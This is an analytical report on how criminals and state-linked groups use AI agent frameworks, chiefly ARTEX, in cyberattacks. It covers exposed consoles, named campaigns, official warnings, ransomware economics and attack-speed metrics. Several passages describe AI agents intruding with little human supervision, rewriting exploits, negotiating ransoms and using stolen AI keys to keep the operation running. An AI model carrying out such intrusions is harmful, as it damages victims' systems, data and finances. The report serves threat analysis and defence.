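The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on 13 November, dates ARTEX's release to July 2026, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August. The developer put it on GitHub under the name Autumn-27, and within ten weeks between 1,500 and 2,000 users had starred (bookmarked) it.

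The user gives ARTEX a goal in ordinary language. Several AI agents with different specialities then turn the goal into commands and run them with little further help from the user. The user also has to connect a model, and on the attackers' installations that investigators examined, it was most often a cheap Chinese one.

Attackers were using ARTEX by August at the latest. On 8 October the developer, whom the press has identified as a Chinese security engineer, wrote that malicious actors had abused the tool, denied responsibility for their crimes and withdrew the code. By then other people had already copied and archived the code, adapted it for local users and developed their own versions, and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO was available.

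The withdrawal probably had some effect, since a beginner now has to find a copy and trust that nobody has tampered with it. But the developer could not withdraw the copies people already had, and a framework is far smaller and easier to share than an open-weight model.

### Counting ARTEX consoles

Users control ARTEX through a console, a web page on the machine where it runs. Some leave this page visible to the whole internet, so companies that scan the internet can count these machines. Lake (2026) reports in *ARTEX* that one such company, Censys, found 1,465 of them. The FBI gave a figure of more than 1,600 for early November, which Greig also attributes to Censys, so the two counts are not independent.

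ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), relaying an article in The Hacker News, gives a much larger figure of 8,427 exposed consoles between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596, or 90 percent, first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the code. The larger total includes every console that appeared at any time in that period, even for a day, and may count one twice if it moved to a new address. The Censys figure is closer to a snapshot, so the difference between the two does not mean that ARTEX use grew fivefold in November.

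Not every console belongs to an attacker. Security researchers install ARTEX to study it, and companies' own test teams use it for its intended purpose. The warnings may even have caused some of the growth after 8 October, because defenders who read about a new threat often want to try it. However, a scan cannot detect consoles on private networks or behind firewalls, where a careful attacker would keep them.

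The counts are therefore good evidence that ARTEX kept spreading after its withdrawal, but they don't reliably measure how many criminals have it. If one in ten of the 1,600 consoles belonged to an attacker, attackers would have 160 installations, each able to work on several targets at once. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the real share. Confirmed attacks are much rarer than consoles. Switzerland's cyber security agency, for example, has confirmed five attacks that involved AI agents.

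### Banks, companies and stolen AI accounts

The best-documented harm from criminal use of ARTEX was in South Korea, where attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The FBI describes the attacks as financially motivated. The security company CrowdStrike called the attacker unknown in the title of its report, so there is little basis for judging the attacker's skill. The theft caused a national scandal, as did ARTEX attacks in Japan. Jones (2026) reports in *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector* that the attacks in Japan affected dozens of companies.

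More is public about a group Microsoft tracks as Storm-3358. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) says this financially motivated group began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October. According to Jones, it operates from Cambodia and has attacked banks and other companies in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. It broke in through flaws in the victims' websites, then installed programs that gave it remote control.

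Storm-3358 looks like a mid-tier group in this report's sense. It wants money, has working skills, and used ARTEX alongside conventional hacking tools. This suggests its members already knew how to break into a company and used ARTEX to save time. Neither Microsoft's summary nor Jones gives the number of victims or the amount stolen, so it isn't clear how much time the group saved or whether it made more money as a result.

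Amazon found that groups with links to China used ARTEX to steal the digital keys that customers use to pay for AI services, then used the stolen keys to run the agents that searched for more keys. Greig quotes Amazon calling this "a self-sustaining operation". Because the thieves had no AI bill, they avoided paying for failed attempts, one of the few costs of running agents at scale. Stolen keys could also supply underground sellers of access to closed models. Another campaign used faked live video to try to pass the identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

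Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said that operations like these ran for long periods "with minimal human intervention". This is the strongest claim of autonomy in any of the criminal cases. But searching for exposed keys is repetitive and has a clear sign of success, so an agent can do it unsupervised more easily than it can extort money from a hospital.

### The ConnectWise compromise

The largest count of affected organisations in the FBI's November notice comes from a state-linked attack, not an ordinary criminal one. In October, attackers compromised a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, a company whose products other firms use to manage their customers' computers. This was a supply-chain attack, in which intruders break into a supplier to reach the organisations that depend on it. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise*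 (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group linked to China.

The number of victims is uncertain because the FBI's notice exists in two versions. According to the FBI's own document, the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", which are individual customers' separate areas in a shared cloud service, in this case Microsoft 365. The copy in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), from 19 November, instead has "attempted sign-ins" to the same number of tenants.

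The two wordings could describe the same events. If the attackers took login details for 2,250 customers and tried them all, the theft enabled access to every one, even if many attempts failed. Alternatively, the second wording may be a correction. Stanton (2026) was still reporting the stronger version in *What is ARTEX?* on 17 November, two days before the weaker one appeared. Either way, 2,250 is best treated as the number of organisations the attackers tried to enter, and the number they entered could be much lower.

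State groups have used ARTEX widely. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have abused it. Microsoft's naming system assigns two to China and two to North Korea. The others are Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. Only one of the six is plainly an ordinary criminal group, though North Korea's hackers also steal money. CrowdStrike linked another group, Vapor Panda, to an October campaign that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike uses the name Panda for groups linked to China.

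It is unusual for state hackers and bank thieves to use the same free program, though states have long borrowed public tools because they are cheap and make it harder to tell who is responsible. Storm-3358 got ARTEX at the same time as the state hackers, whereas with EternalBlue and Coruna, criminals had to wait until a state's tools leaked or somebody resold them. Sharing ARTEX does not make Storm-3358 as capable as a state group.

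### The European Commission

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that ARTEX was reportedly behind an incident that compromised the European Commission in October. The Commission has confirmed a cyberattack in which the attackers used AI. The Commission is prominent and presumably better protected than most companies, so the incident would be important if a criminal group had carried it out with a free tool.

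But Martin does not name an attacker, and a political institution is a more natural target for a spy than for an extortionist. "Compromised" can also mean anything from one forgotten website to the internal network. Until investigators publish more, the incident shows that somebody used AI successfully against part of a major government body, but it is little evidence of what mid-tier criminals can do.

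### The FBI's and the NCSC's readings

Officials in the United States and Britain have drawn different lessons from these attacks. In a November notice, the FBI warned that ARTEX lets "threat actors with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Britain's NCSC took a calmer view eleven days later in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, though it reported a rise in such attacks. It wrote that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, that the tools the agents use "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", and that the activity is noisy and therefore easy to detect.

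The statement about capability concerns only the programs that the agents run. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes these as common, off-the-shelf security software. Anyone could already download them, but using them well took experience, and an agentic framework now supplies some of that experience. The NCSC accepts this, and credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability" because they work quickly, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run.

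So AI can increase the number of people able to carry out attacks without making new kinds of attack possible. As the NCSC implies, an organisation without old weaknesses has little to fear from these attackers. The FBI's point matters more for an organisation with a forgotten password or an unpatched server, because someone who could not have exploited that mistake a year ago may now be able to.

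The FBI's claim about minimal expertise still goes beyond the published evidence. Its notice does not describe a beginner who completed a complex intrusion with ARTEX. The groups Microsoft names are established, and it says they use the framework "to accelerate their existing workflows". The FortiGate attacker is the best example of someone with little skill, but that campaign predated ARTEX and stalled wherever the defences were good. It seems that beginners can now attack many badly protected organisations at once, but it is unproven whether they can manage a complicated intrusion into a well-run company.

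The large number of exposed consoles may slightly support the FBI's view. Leaving the controls of a hacking tool open to the internet is a basic mistake, so at least some users do not know what they are doing. But skilled people make the same mistake, and some of the consoles belong to researchers who have no reason to hide them.

The two agencies' views were already closer than their notices suggest. On 17 November, a week before the NCSC's post, and after the FBI's warning had spread widely on social media, the FBI explained that criminals and states were running "familiar techniques at machine speed", which is nearly the NCSC's position. Stanton notes that officials had not linked ARTEX to that week's widespread technology outages in America, although the timing led some people to suspect a link.

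The FBI agrees that ARTEX is noisy, but warns that defenders may have little time to act on the alerts, as some attackers gained privileged access within three hours. Detection helps only if somebody is there to respond, and the NCSC's cases include attacks that caused downtime and others that gave the intruder a foothold. The evidence is also biased, because agencies learn mainly about attacks that somebody noticed. A quiet group using a modified framework would not be in their figures, and the NCSC warns that future frameworks may put more emphasis on stealth.

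On 5 December the FBI extended its warning beyond ARTEX. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) calls ARTEX one example of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" and describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. "Super Intelligence" is the American government's new term for AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

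The FBI named no victims or culprits in this notice and did not say how many incidents there were, so the notice is weak evidence of what criminals in particular have achieved. The phrase "largely automated" also allows for some human involvement, and ThreatRoundup reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the agents.

### The cases against the standard of a state unit

The table includes the ConnectWise attack for comparison, although a state-linked group carried it out.

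| Case | Operator's skill | Human role | Novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | High, according to Anthropic | Chose the approach; left some decisions to the AI | Known methods; AI also set the ransoms | At least 17 organisations targeted; payments unknown |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Capable | Directed every stage | Known methods, carried out faster | Nine agencies breached; some institutions dispute it |
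| FortiGate firewalls, 2026 | Limited | Ran the campaign with AI's help; abandoned hard targets | None; weak passwords | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries |
| South Korean finance, 2026 | Unknown | At least set the goal | Familiar techniques with a new framework | Data on about 67,000 people stolen |
| Storm-3358, 2026 | Working skill, to judge by its methods | Combined ARTEX with conventional tools | Familiar techniques with a new framework | Banks and other companies attacked; losses unknown |
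| Theft of AI keys, 2026 | Unknown | Little, according to Amazon | Stolen keys paid for further theft | Large-scale theft; number of victims unknown |
| European Commission, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Compromise of unknown extent |
| ConnectWise, 2026 (state-linked) | State group | At least set the goal | Attack through a supplier, accelerated by AI | Access or attempted access to more than 2,250 customers |

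None of the criminal cases meets TAO's standard, which is to break into whatever difficult target it is given and stay there for months. The Mexican operator came closest in choosing targets, since nine agencies of one government were probably not picked at random, but no public evidence shows that they were hard to break into. The most original criminal effort is still the zero-day exploit that Google reported in May, which seems to have done little harm.

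No criminal in the table is known to have done anything as damaging as Conti's attack on the Irish health service, which Conti carried out without AI agents. But Conti had dozens of people on its payroll. One person seems to have carried out each of the 2025 extortion and the Mexican breach, and an individual or a small group seems to have run the FortiGate campaign.

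## Why mid-tier groups stand to gain most, and what still limits them

The 2025 extortionist and the Mexican operator both seem to have been skilled and working alone. CrowdStrike thinks mid-tier attackers, who have some skill but limited resources, gain the most from AI. Others think beginners or states gain more.

### The argument for the middle

In its *2026 Global Threat Report*, which covers 2025, CrowdStrike judges that "moderately resourced" attackers very probably benefit most from AI. Its example is Punk Spider, its name for the gang behind the Akira ransomware.

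CSIS also says that mid-tier groups stand to gain most, and explains why. Beginners can get a model to write malware but often can't judge its quality. Elite units can, but they already have people who write malware. In 2025 the Russian state group Fancy Bear built a language model into malware it used against Ukrainian government bodies, and CrowdStrike found it no more effective than ordinary malware. Mid-tier groups know enough to check a model's work but have too few people to do everything they know how to do, so extra labour helps them a lot.

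Akira is a weak example of a mid-tier group gaining from AI. CrowdStrike, which calls the gang Punk Spider, counted 198 of its intrusions in 2025, up 134 percent from the year before, and found that it used AI to write small scripts for tasks such as destroying evidence. But Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, gives another reason for the increase. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) says Akira's attacks reached record numbers in July and August 2025 because the gang was exploiting one particular vulnerability. CrowdStrike's report also lists Punk Spider among "sophisticated" gangs, so Akira is at best at the top of the middle tier. The case shows that skilled criminals use AI to save time, but not that they gain more from it than anyone else.

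### Faulty ransomware

There is more direct evidence about beginners. The ransomware group FunkSec openly said that AI had helped write its code. CrowdStrike found that the group's ransomware, FunkLocker, had the same encryption flaws as another program, RALord. The flaws were specific to templates produced by WormGPT, a model without safeguards.

Encryption mistakes can leave a ransomware gang unpaid. If the encryption is too weak, victims can recover their files without paying. If it destroys the files, the gang has nothing to sell, and later victims may hear that paying is pointless. A competent programmer would test recovery before using the program on anyone. CSIS says that a service called Xanthorox AI sells malicious code with instructions for as little as $300, but that the output of such tools often contains serious errors.

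### Which mistakes agents can correct

In *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, published in Communications of the ACM, Vakaris Noreika of Nord Security argues that beginners gain more because they start from nothing. *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, on Schneier on Security, describes a growing gap between skill and ability, in which people can do damage with methods they don't understand. It also acknowledges that AI still works better for skilled attackers.

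The case that beginners stand to gain from AI is stronger than it was when FunkSec was writing its ransomware, because agents can now correct many of their own errors. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy with nobody checking its work. According to Axios, one hacker used agents for most of JadePuffer, a ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026. The agents' work included the negotiation, and one agent rewrote its exploit in 31 seconds and carried on. Crystal Morin of Sysdig thought someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same.

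But JadePuffer also contained mistakes that an experienced extortionist would probably have caught. Aaron Walton of Expel pointed out that the model may have made up the bitcoin address, and that the attacker had not encrypted the data in a way that allowed recovery. A victim who wanted to pay might have had nowhere to send the money, and paying would not have recovered the data.

An agent can correct a failed exploit because the failure is immediately obvious, but a wrong bitcoin address causes no error message, and the attacker learns of it only when no money arrives. Experience will therefore probably stay useful for the business side of extortion after agents have made it less important for the hacking. That advantage may not last, because a beginner can copy a working payment method or rent tested ransomware from an established group. CrowdStrike expects the errors that make human checking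 necessary to become less common.

### The argument for states

States have long lists of targets, can pay for large amounts of computing power and can benefit from information that no victim would pay to protect. Five of the six groups that Microsoft listed as abusing ARTEX are linked to states. CrowdStrike also expects sophisticated attackers to use agents for lightly supervised attacks because they have the resources. This is hard to reconcile with its claim about mid-tier groups, unless that claim is only about 2025.

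North Korea is the most profitable example. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) reports a Chainalysis estimate that the country took about 59 percent of the more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025. CSIS attributes roughly $2 billion to a scheme in which North Koreans use AI to get remote jobs at Western companies under false identities, sometimes three or four at a time. But CrowdStrike says a different North Korean group stole $1.46 billion of that money in a single attack through a software supplier. If so, CSIS can't be right, because most of the money came from that one theft. CrowdStrike does not say that AI made the theft possible.

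### How to measure the gain

The disagreement is partly about what "most" means. In the following invented example, each kind of attacker makes 100 attempts on similar targets.

| Attacker | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Multiple | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Mid-tier group | 20 | 60 | 3 | 40 |
| State unit | 80 | 95 | 1.2 | 15 |

The beginner improves by the largest multiple, while the mid-tier group gets the most additional break-ins. The state might still gain the most value if one of its 15 extra break-ins is at a foreign ministry. There are also far more potential beginners than mid-tier groups, so beginners could add more attacks in total even if each achieves little.

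Measuring the actual gains would take a controlled uplift study, in which people of similar skill attempt the same tasks with and without AI. CrowdStrike, CSIS and Noreika don't offer such a comparison, and base their rankings on cases and professional judgement.

Security researchers could adapt the design of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which gave novices extended use of several models on computer-based biology tasks. The researchers catalogued 28 kinds of behaviour, including deference to the model, and tried to find when the model's help stopped being useful or made people's work worse. A version for hacking would need experienced participants as well as novices, because the argument that mid-tier groups gain most depends on the difference between them.

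*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes how Amazon tested the model for hacking risks through studies of experts working with it and automated tests, including 40 public hacking puzzles that the model had to solve in a single response. The puzzles test the model working alone, so they can't show how much it helps a human attacker. Studies of experts can show whether AI helps skilled people, but not whether it helps them more than it helps beginners.

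### A labour example

Even a large saving of time on hacking does not increase a gang's output by the same factor, because extortion also involves other work. The hours in this example are invented.

| Work for one extortion | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | 40 | 4 |
| Working inside the network | 60 | 6 |
| Negotiation and payment | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 60 |

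AI cuts the time spent on the first two tasks by 90 percent, but the total falls only from 150 hours to 60. The same people can therefore carry out 2.5 times as many extortions (150/60), not ten times as many. Even if the hacking took no time, they could carry out only three times as many (150/50). Spending ten hours checking the AI's work would reduce the gain from 2.5 times to about 2.1.

AI could also automate some of the remaining 50 hours. JadePuffer's agents negotiated with the victim, and Jack Alexander of the security company Quorum Cyber, writing for the professional association ISACA, says that a now-defunct ransomware group called Global advertised AI chatbots to its affiliates. If AI also halved the time for negotiation and payment, the total would be 35 hours and output would rise 4.3 times. Gangs can also save labour without AI by stealing data and skipping encryption, which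 Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes as costly and labour-intensive to deploy across a network.

### Victims who do not pay

Extra extortion attempts bring in money only if victims pay, and most now refuse. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the share of its clients who paid fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, and to 15 percent where the attackers had only stolen data. Payment rates rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80 percent of incidents still ended without payment. The average payment fell 45 percent to about $1.03 million, while the median rose from $150,000 to $400,000. Coveware thinks criminals are demanding more from medium-sized companies while large ones increasingly refuse to pay millions.

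*Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) gives figures from GuidePoint, another company that negotiates for victims. The share of its clients who paid fell from 50 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to just under 21 percent a year later, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. A gang's average income per negotiated case therefore fell by 45 percent, from $120,000 to about $66,000. With that drop, the gang in the labour example would carry out 2.5 times as many extortions but earn only about 1.4 times as much. These figures are imprecise, because GuidePoint's latest payment rate comes from 29 cases, about six of which ended in payment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports a similar pattern for all of 2025, based on Chainalysis data. The number of victims rose by half, but total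 payments fell by 8 percent.

Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a much higher payment rate, 48 percent, but only among victims whose data was encrypted. A company that can't work has a stronger reason to pay than one that would get only a criminal's promise to delete stolen files. Coveware expects that some gangs may return to disruptive attacks for this reason, which would bring back some of the labour they saved.

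Better exploits don't solve the problem of victims refusing to pay either. Cl0p has repeatedly bought a zero-day in widely used business software, stolen data from as many organisations as possible and tried to extort them all. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly a quarter of victims paid in the first such campaign, in 2021, and that Cl0p probably made tens of millions of dollars. In 2026 Cl0p named about 71 victims of an attack on Windchill, a program for managing product designs, and Hinton reports that GuidePoint had confirmed no payments. The stolen files were mostly engineering documents, which put less legal pressure on a company than its customers' personal data would. AI could have found that zero-day more cheaply, but the documents would have been no more useful for extortion.

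### Trust, laundering and arrest

Victims who pay a ransom rely on criminals' promises, and criminals have broken many of them. When police took down the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, they found data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a new group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group had kept samples and the victims' names, according to Coveware. A small new group has no record of keeping its promises, so it may find it even harder to persuade victims to pay. Using AI to attack more companies doesn't solve this problem, and could make it worse if careless newcomers break more promises.

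Criminals can't rely on one another either. In September, somebody using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known extortion group, broke into Cl0p's website and demanded money and a public apology, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026). Researchers were unsure whether the real ShinyHunters was responsible.

Money laundering is easier to buy. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites a Chainalysis estimate that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, out of more than $82 billion laundered worldwide. A mid-tier group can therefore hire launderers instead of learning the work. But it presumably has to give them a share, trust them with the money and accept the risk that the police are watching them.

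AI also offers little protection from arrest. Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old suspected of links to ShinyHunters in September, and Jordan reportedly detained another alleged member, who was said to be cooperating with American authorities. Spanish and German police dismantled the KillSec ransomware operation and arrested three people, including a 16-year-old suspected of running it. A smaller crew has fewer people who could inform on it, but it loses a larger share of its members with each arrest.

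### Smaller crews and fewer partners

If AI does more of the work, a group could manage with fewer members. An affiliate might also stop sharing proceeds with a ransomware group, since the affiliate could use AI-written ransomware or skip encryption.

The ransomware market has become less concentrated, as one would expect if AI tools were helping mid-tier groups. Check Point counted 117 active ransomware names in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the second, and 42 of them were new. Davison (2026) reports in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* that the ten largest groups' share of victims fell from 71 percent in the first quarter to 58 percent in the second and 49 percent in the third. GuidePoint's count of active groups rose from 76 to 112 in a year.

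But there are other explanations. ISACA points to services such as DragonForce's, which let a new group use somebody else's ransomware and infrastructure under its own name. Some names are also short-lived. Orova listed 35 victims in August and two in September. Coveware's cases also don't show a steady move towards working alone. Independent attackers, whom it calls lone wolves, accounted for 17 percent of its cases in the second quarter and 6 percent in the third.

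AI may not put access brokers out of business. The Record cites figures from the company Darkweb IQ showing that the average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Chainalysis thinks AI and programs that steal passwords in bulk are helping to industrialise the supply. A gang with a good AI agent could find its own way in, but at $439 it might prefer to buy access and spend its time on the rest of the attack. Total payments to brokers have stayed at about $14 million a year, so there is little sign that gangs have stopped using them.

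### Tailored targets and suppliers

Easier research would let a group choose its victims more carefully. The Silent Ransom Group already does this with American law firms. Its members phone individual lawyers, posing as technical support, and some have walked into offices to get access to computers. Coveware attributes unusually large payments in the second quarter to this campaign, because law firms hold their clients' confidential information. AI could help a less patient group study each firm and write convincing messages, but a person would still have to make any office visits.

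GuidePoint also expects more attacks on organisations that used to be too small or obscure to justify a person's time. The two predictions are compatible, because lower costs make it worthwhile both to study a rich target and to attack a poor one. So far, Check Point has found little change in the industries and countries that gangs attack, and it thinks they still choose many victims because they are easy to reach.

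Attacks through suppliers make negotiation a larger share of the work, because one intrusion produces many victims. Suppose the gang in the labour example breaks into one supplier in 100 hours and then spends 50 hours negotiating with each of ten customers. Cutting the hacking time by 90 percent reduces the total from 600 hours to 510, so the gang gets about 18 percent more done. Supplier attacks can still be attractive because they spare the gang nine other intrusions, but AI that only speeds up hacking adds little to them. Companies are also getting tired of these attacks, according to Coveware, and a company that has been through one is less likely to see any point in negotiating.

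### Attribution

Investigators often identify a group by its habits, such as coding style, second-language mistakes or regular working hours. CSIS warns that AI can remove these clues by making code and text more alike and by spreading activity across the day. The native-level English in Coruna's notes, for example, would be much weaker evidence of the author's origin if a language model could have written them.

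AI can also create misleading connections. FunkLocker and RALord share unusual flaws, which would once have suggested a common author. Both got them from WormGPT, so the flaws alone don't show that the two groups have ever had contact. But careless users also leave new kinds of evidence. Axios mentions attackers who forgot to remove instructions to AI models from their malware, and those instructions may reveal more about the attackers' plans than the code does.

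CSIS thinks that if attacks become harder to attribute, indictments, sanctions and diplomatic pressure would weaken, because a government has to know whom to punish. This matters more for states, which can deny responsibility, than for extortionists, who have to contact their victims and collect money. Investigators can still follow the payment even if an AI model disguises who wrote the ransom note.

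## How AI changes the speed and number of attacks

If AI lets a gang carry out two or three extortions in the time one used to take, attacks should become faster and more frequent. "Faster" can mean that intruders get through a network sooner or start using a newly published flaw sooner. There may also be more attacks in a month, even if each takes as long as before. Security companies and governments publish figures on all of these, but few isolate the effect of AI.

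### The speed of one intrusion

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second machine. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for the criminal intrusions it observed in 2025 and calls this a 65 percent increase in speed over 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes (29 × 1.65). The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in, according to CrowdStrike's press release (2026).

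The press release links the fall to AI but doesn't compare intruders who used AI with those who didn't. Twenty-seven seconds is too short for a person to look around and decide what to do, so a program probably made the move, and criminals had such programs long before they had language models. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response company, and concludes that breaches in 2025 were not the direct result of AI.

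Mandiant's figures show that criminals can speed up just by reorganising their work. In some attacks, one group gets in and hands the access to another. The median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial infection instead of finding a buyer on a forum. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that only 9 percent of the 2025 investigations involved a hand-off. In one such case, about 70 minutes passed before anyone in the second group started working by hand.

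Average breakout time can also fall without any intruder speeding up, because CrowdStrike can time only intruders who reach a second machine. If five intruders need 10 minutes each and five need an hour, the average is 35 minutes. If defenders then learn to stop four of the slow ones, the average for the remaining six is about 18 minutes. Intruders who steal data from a single online account have no breakout time because they never move to a second machine.

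Another common measure is dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a network before somebody notices. Mandiant's median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, but this does not mean criminals slowed down. Mandiant attributes the rise to the many cases it handled of espionage and of North Koreans working under false identities, for which the median was 122 days.

The figure most directly connected with AI agents comes from the FBI, which says some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. That time includes finding a way in, which the 29-minute figure does not, so it doesn't show that these intrusions were slower.

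| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, criminals (CrowdStrike) | First access | Move to a second machine | About 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes (2025) |
| Hand-off time (Mandiant) | First access | A second group receives access | More than 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds (2025) |
| Dwell time (Mandiant) | First access | Somebody notices | 11 days (2024) | 14 days (2025) |
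| Some ARTEX intrusions (FBI) | Initial targeting | Privileged access | – | Under 3 hours (2026) |

The FBI took the three-hour figure from another source and does not say how many intrusions were that quick. Slow or failed attempts could be far more common. The figure also has no human baseline for comparison. A good penetration tester might need either three hours or three days to break into the same poorly defended network.

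*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a case from Argentina that Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, presented in a talk. An attacker picked a healthcare organisation and asked a model to find a way in, without suggesting what to look at or how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw of a well-known type. A skilled person might have been as quick, but would have had to work for those 90 minutes. At that pace, an attacker running ten agents around the clock could try 160 organisations a day (10 × 24 ÷ 1.5). Most attempts would presumably fail, but they would take almost none of the attacker's time.

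### From publication to attack

Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack. Mandiant counts from the patch's release, which normally comes at about the same time. Google's researchers put the average at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, attackers used flaws before a patch existed.

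Kutscher takes the latest figure to mean that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch is released. An average can't show that, because a few very early attacks can outweigh many later ones. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 120 days before it, the average is −7.5 days, even though customers had five days to install the patch in nine of the ten cases.

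The average delay between a patch and an exploit can fall below zero only if attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists, so AI tools that derive exploits from patches can't produce a negative average on their own. The three flaws that Mandiant met most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days, and Kutscher gives the −7 figure in a passage about espionage groups. If AI cut the delay for the nine known flaws in the example from five days to one, the average would fall to −11.1 days, which a reader could easily mistake for a surge in zero-days.

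VulnCheck found that attackers used a smaller share of exploited flaws on or before the day of publication in the first half of 2026 than in 2025. This doesn't contradict Mandiant's figures, which cover an earlier year and count days instead of flaws, but it is a reason not to assume Mandiant's trend continued into 2026. CrowdStrike's figures are less useful because its two accounts of them differ. Its summary of the report gives a 42 percent increase in zero-days exploited before disclosure, while its press release says attackers exploited 42 percent of vulnerabilities before disclosure. The press release probably misstates the increase as a share.

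For a mid-tier group, the delay between a patch and a working exploit matters more than the overall average. In May 2025 the NCSC said that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. The PaperCut attacks of August 2026 fit that forecast, although one campaign can't establish an average. Researchers had working exploits within a day, and attackers began a mass campaign on the fourth day.

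Time to exploit also measures only how soon the first attacker uses a flaw, while most victims are hit by a later one. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server as a zero-day in 2025, and at least three more exploited it after the patch came out in late July. If AI makes exploits easier to write, later attackers should start using a flaw sooner, even when the first attacker doesn't.

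Faster and more numerous attacks matter most when the flaw is in software that nearly everyone uses. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a rush in late October to install updates after researchers, with AI's help, found two critical flaws in a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. The first criminal to exploit such a flaw could attack only a tiny fraction of those sites, so the danger to the rest depends on how soon hundreds of others can exploit it too.

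### Counting attacks

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. It said organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, but it gave no number.

The NCSC's latest annual statistics don't cover the rise, because they end on 31 August, just before it began. Constantin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year, about five a day. It gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant. In its 2024 review, the NCSC counted 430 incidents that it had handled, up from 371 the year before.

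The apparent 61 percent fall in nationally significant incidents, from 204 in the previous review to 80, is poor evidence that serious attacks became rarer. In April 2026, NCSC head Richard Horne said the number of incidents had stayed "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. At the previous year's rate of 17 a month, there would have been 119 by the end of March, already well over 80. Either Horne meant incidents in general, or the NCSC changed what it counts as nationally significant.

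CrowdStrike's best-known figure is an 89 percent increase in 2025 in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". The figure covers all attacks by groups that use AI, even those in which AI may have played no part. The total could therefore rise without any group becoming more active, if more groups started using AI. For example, it would rise by 90 percent if ten such groups made ten attacks each in one year and 19 groups made ten each in the next.

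CrowdStrike says that most groups that adopted AI increased their attacks, which suggests that individual groups became more active. But growing groups may also be the most likely to try new tools, and CrowdStrike probably has more chances to notice AI use in groups that attack often. Loui said that by November 2026 the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents.

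### Japan's 830 reports

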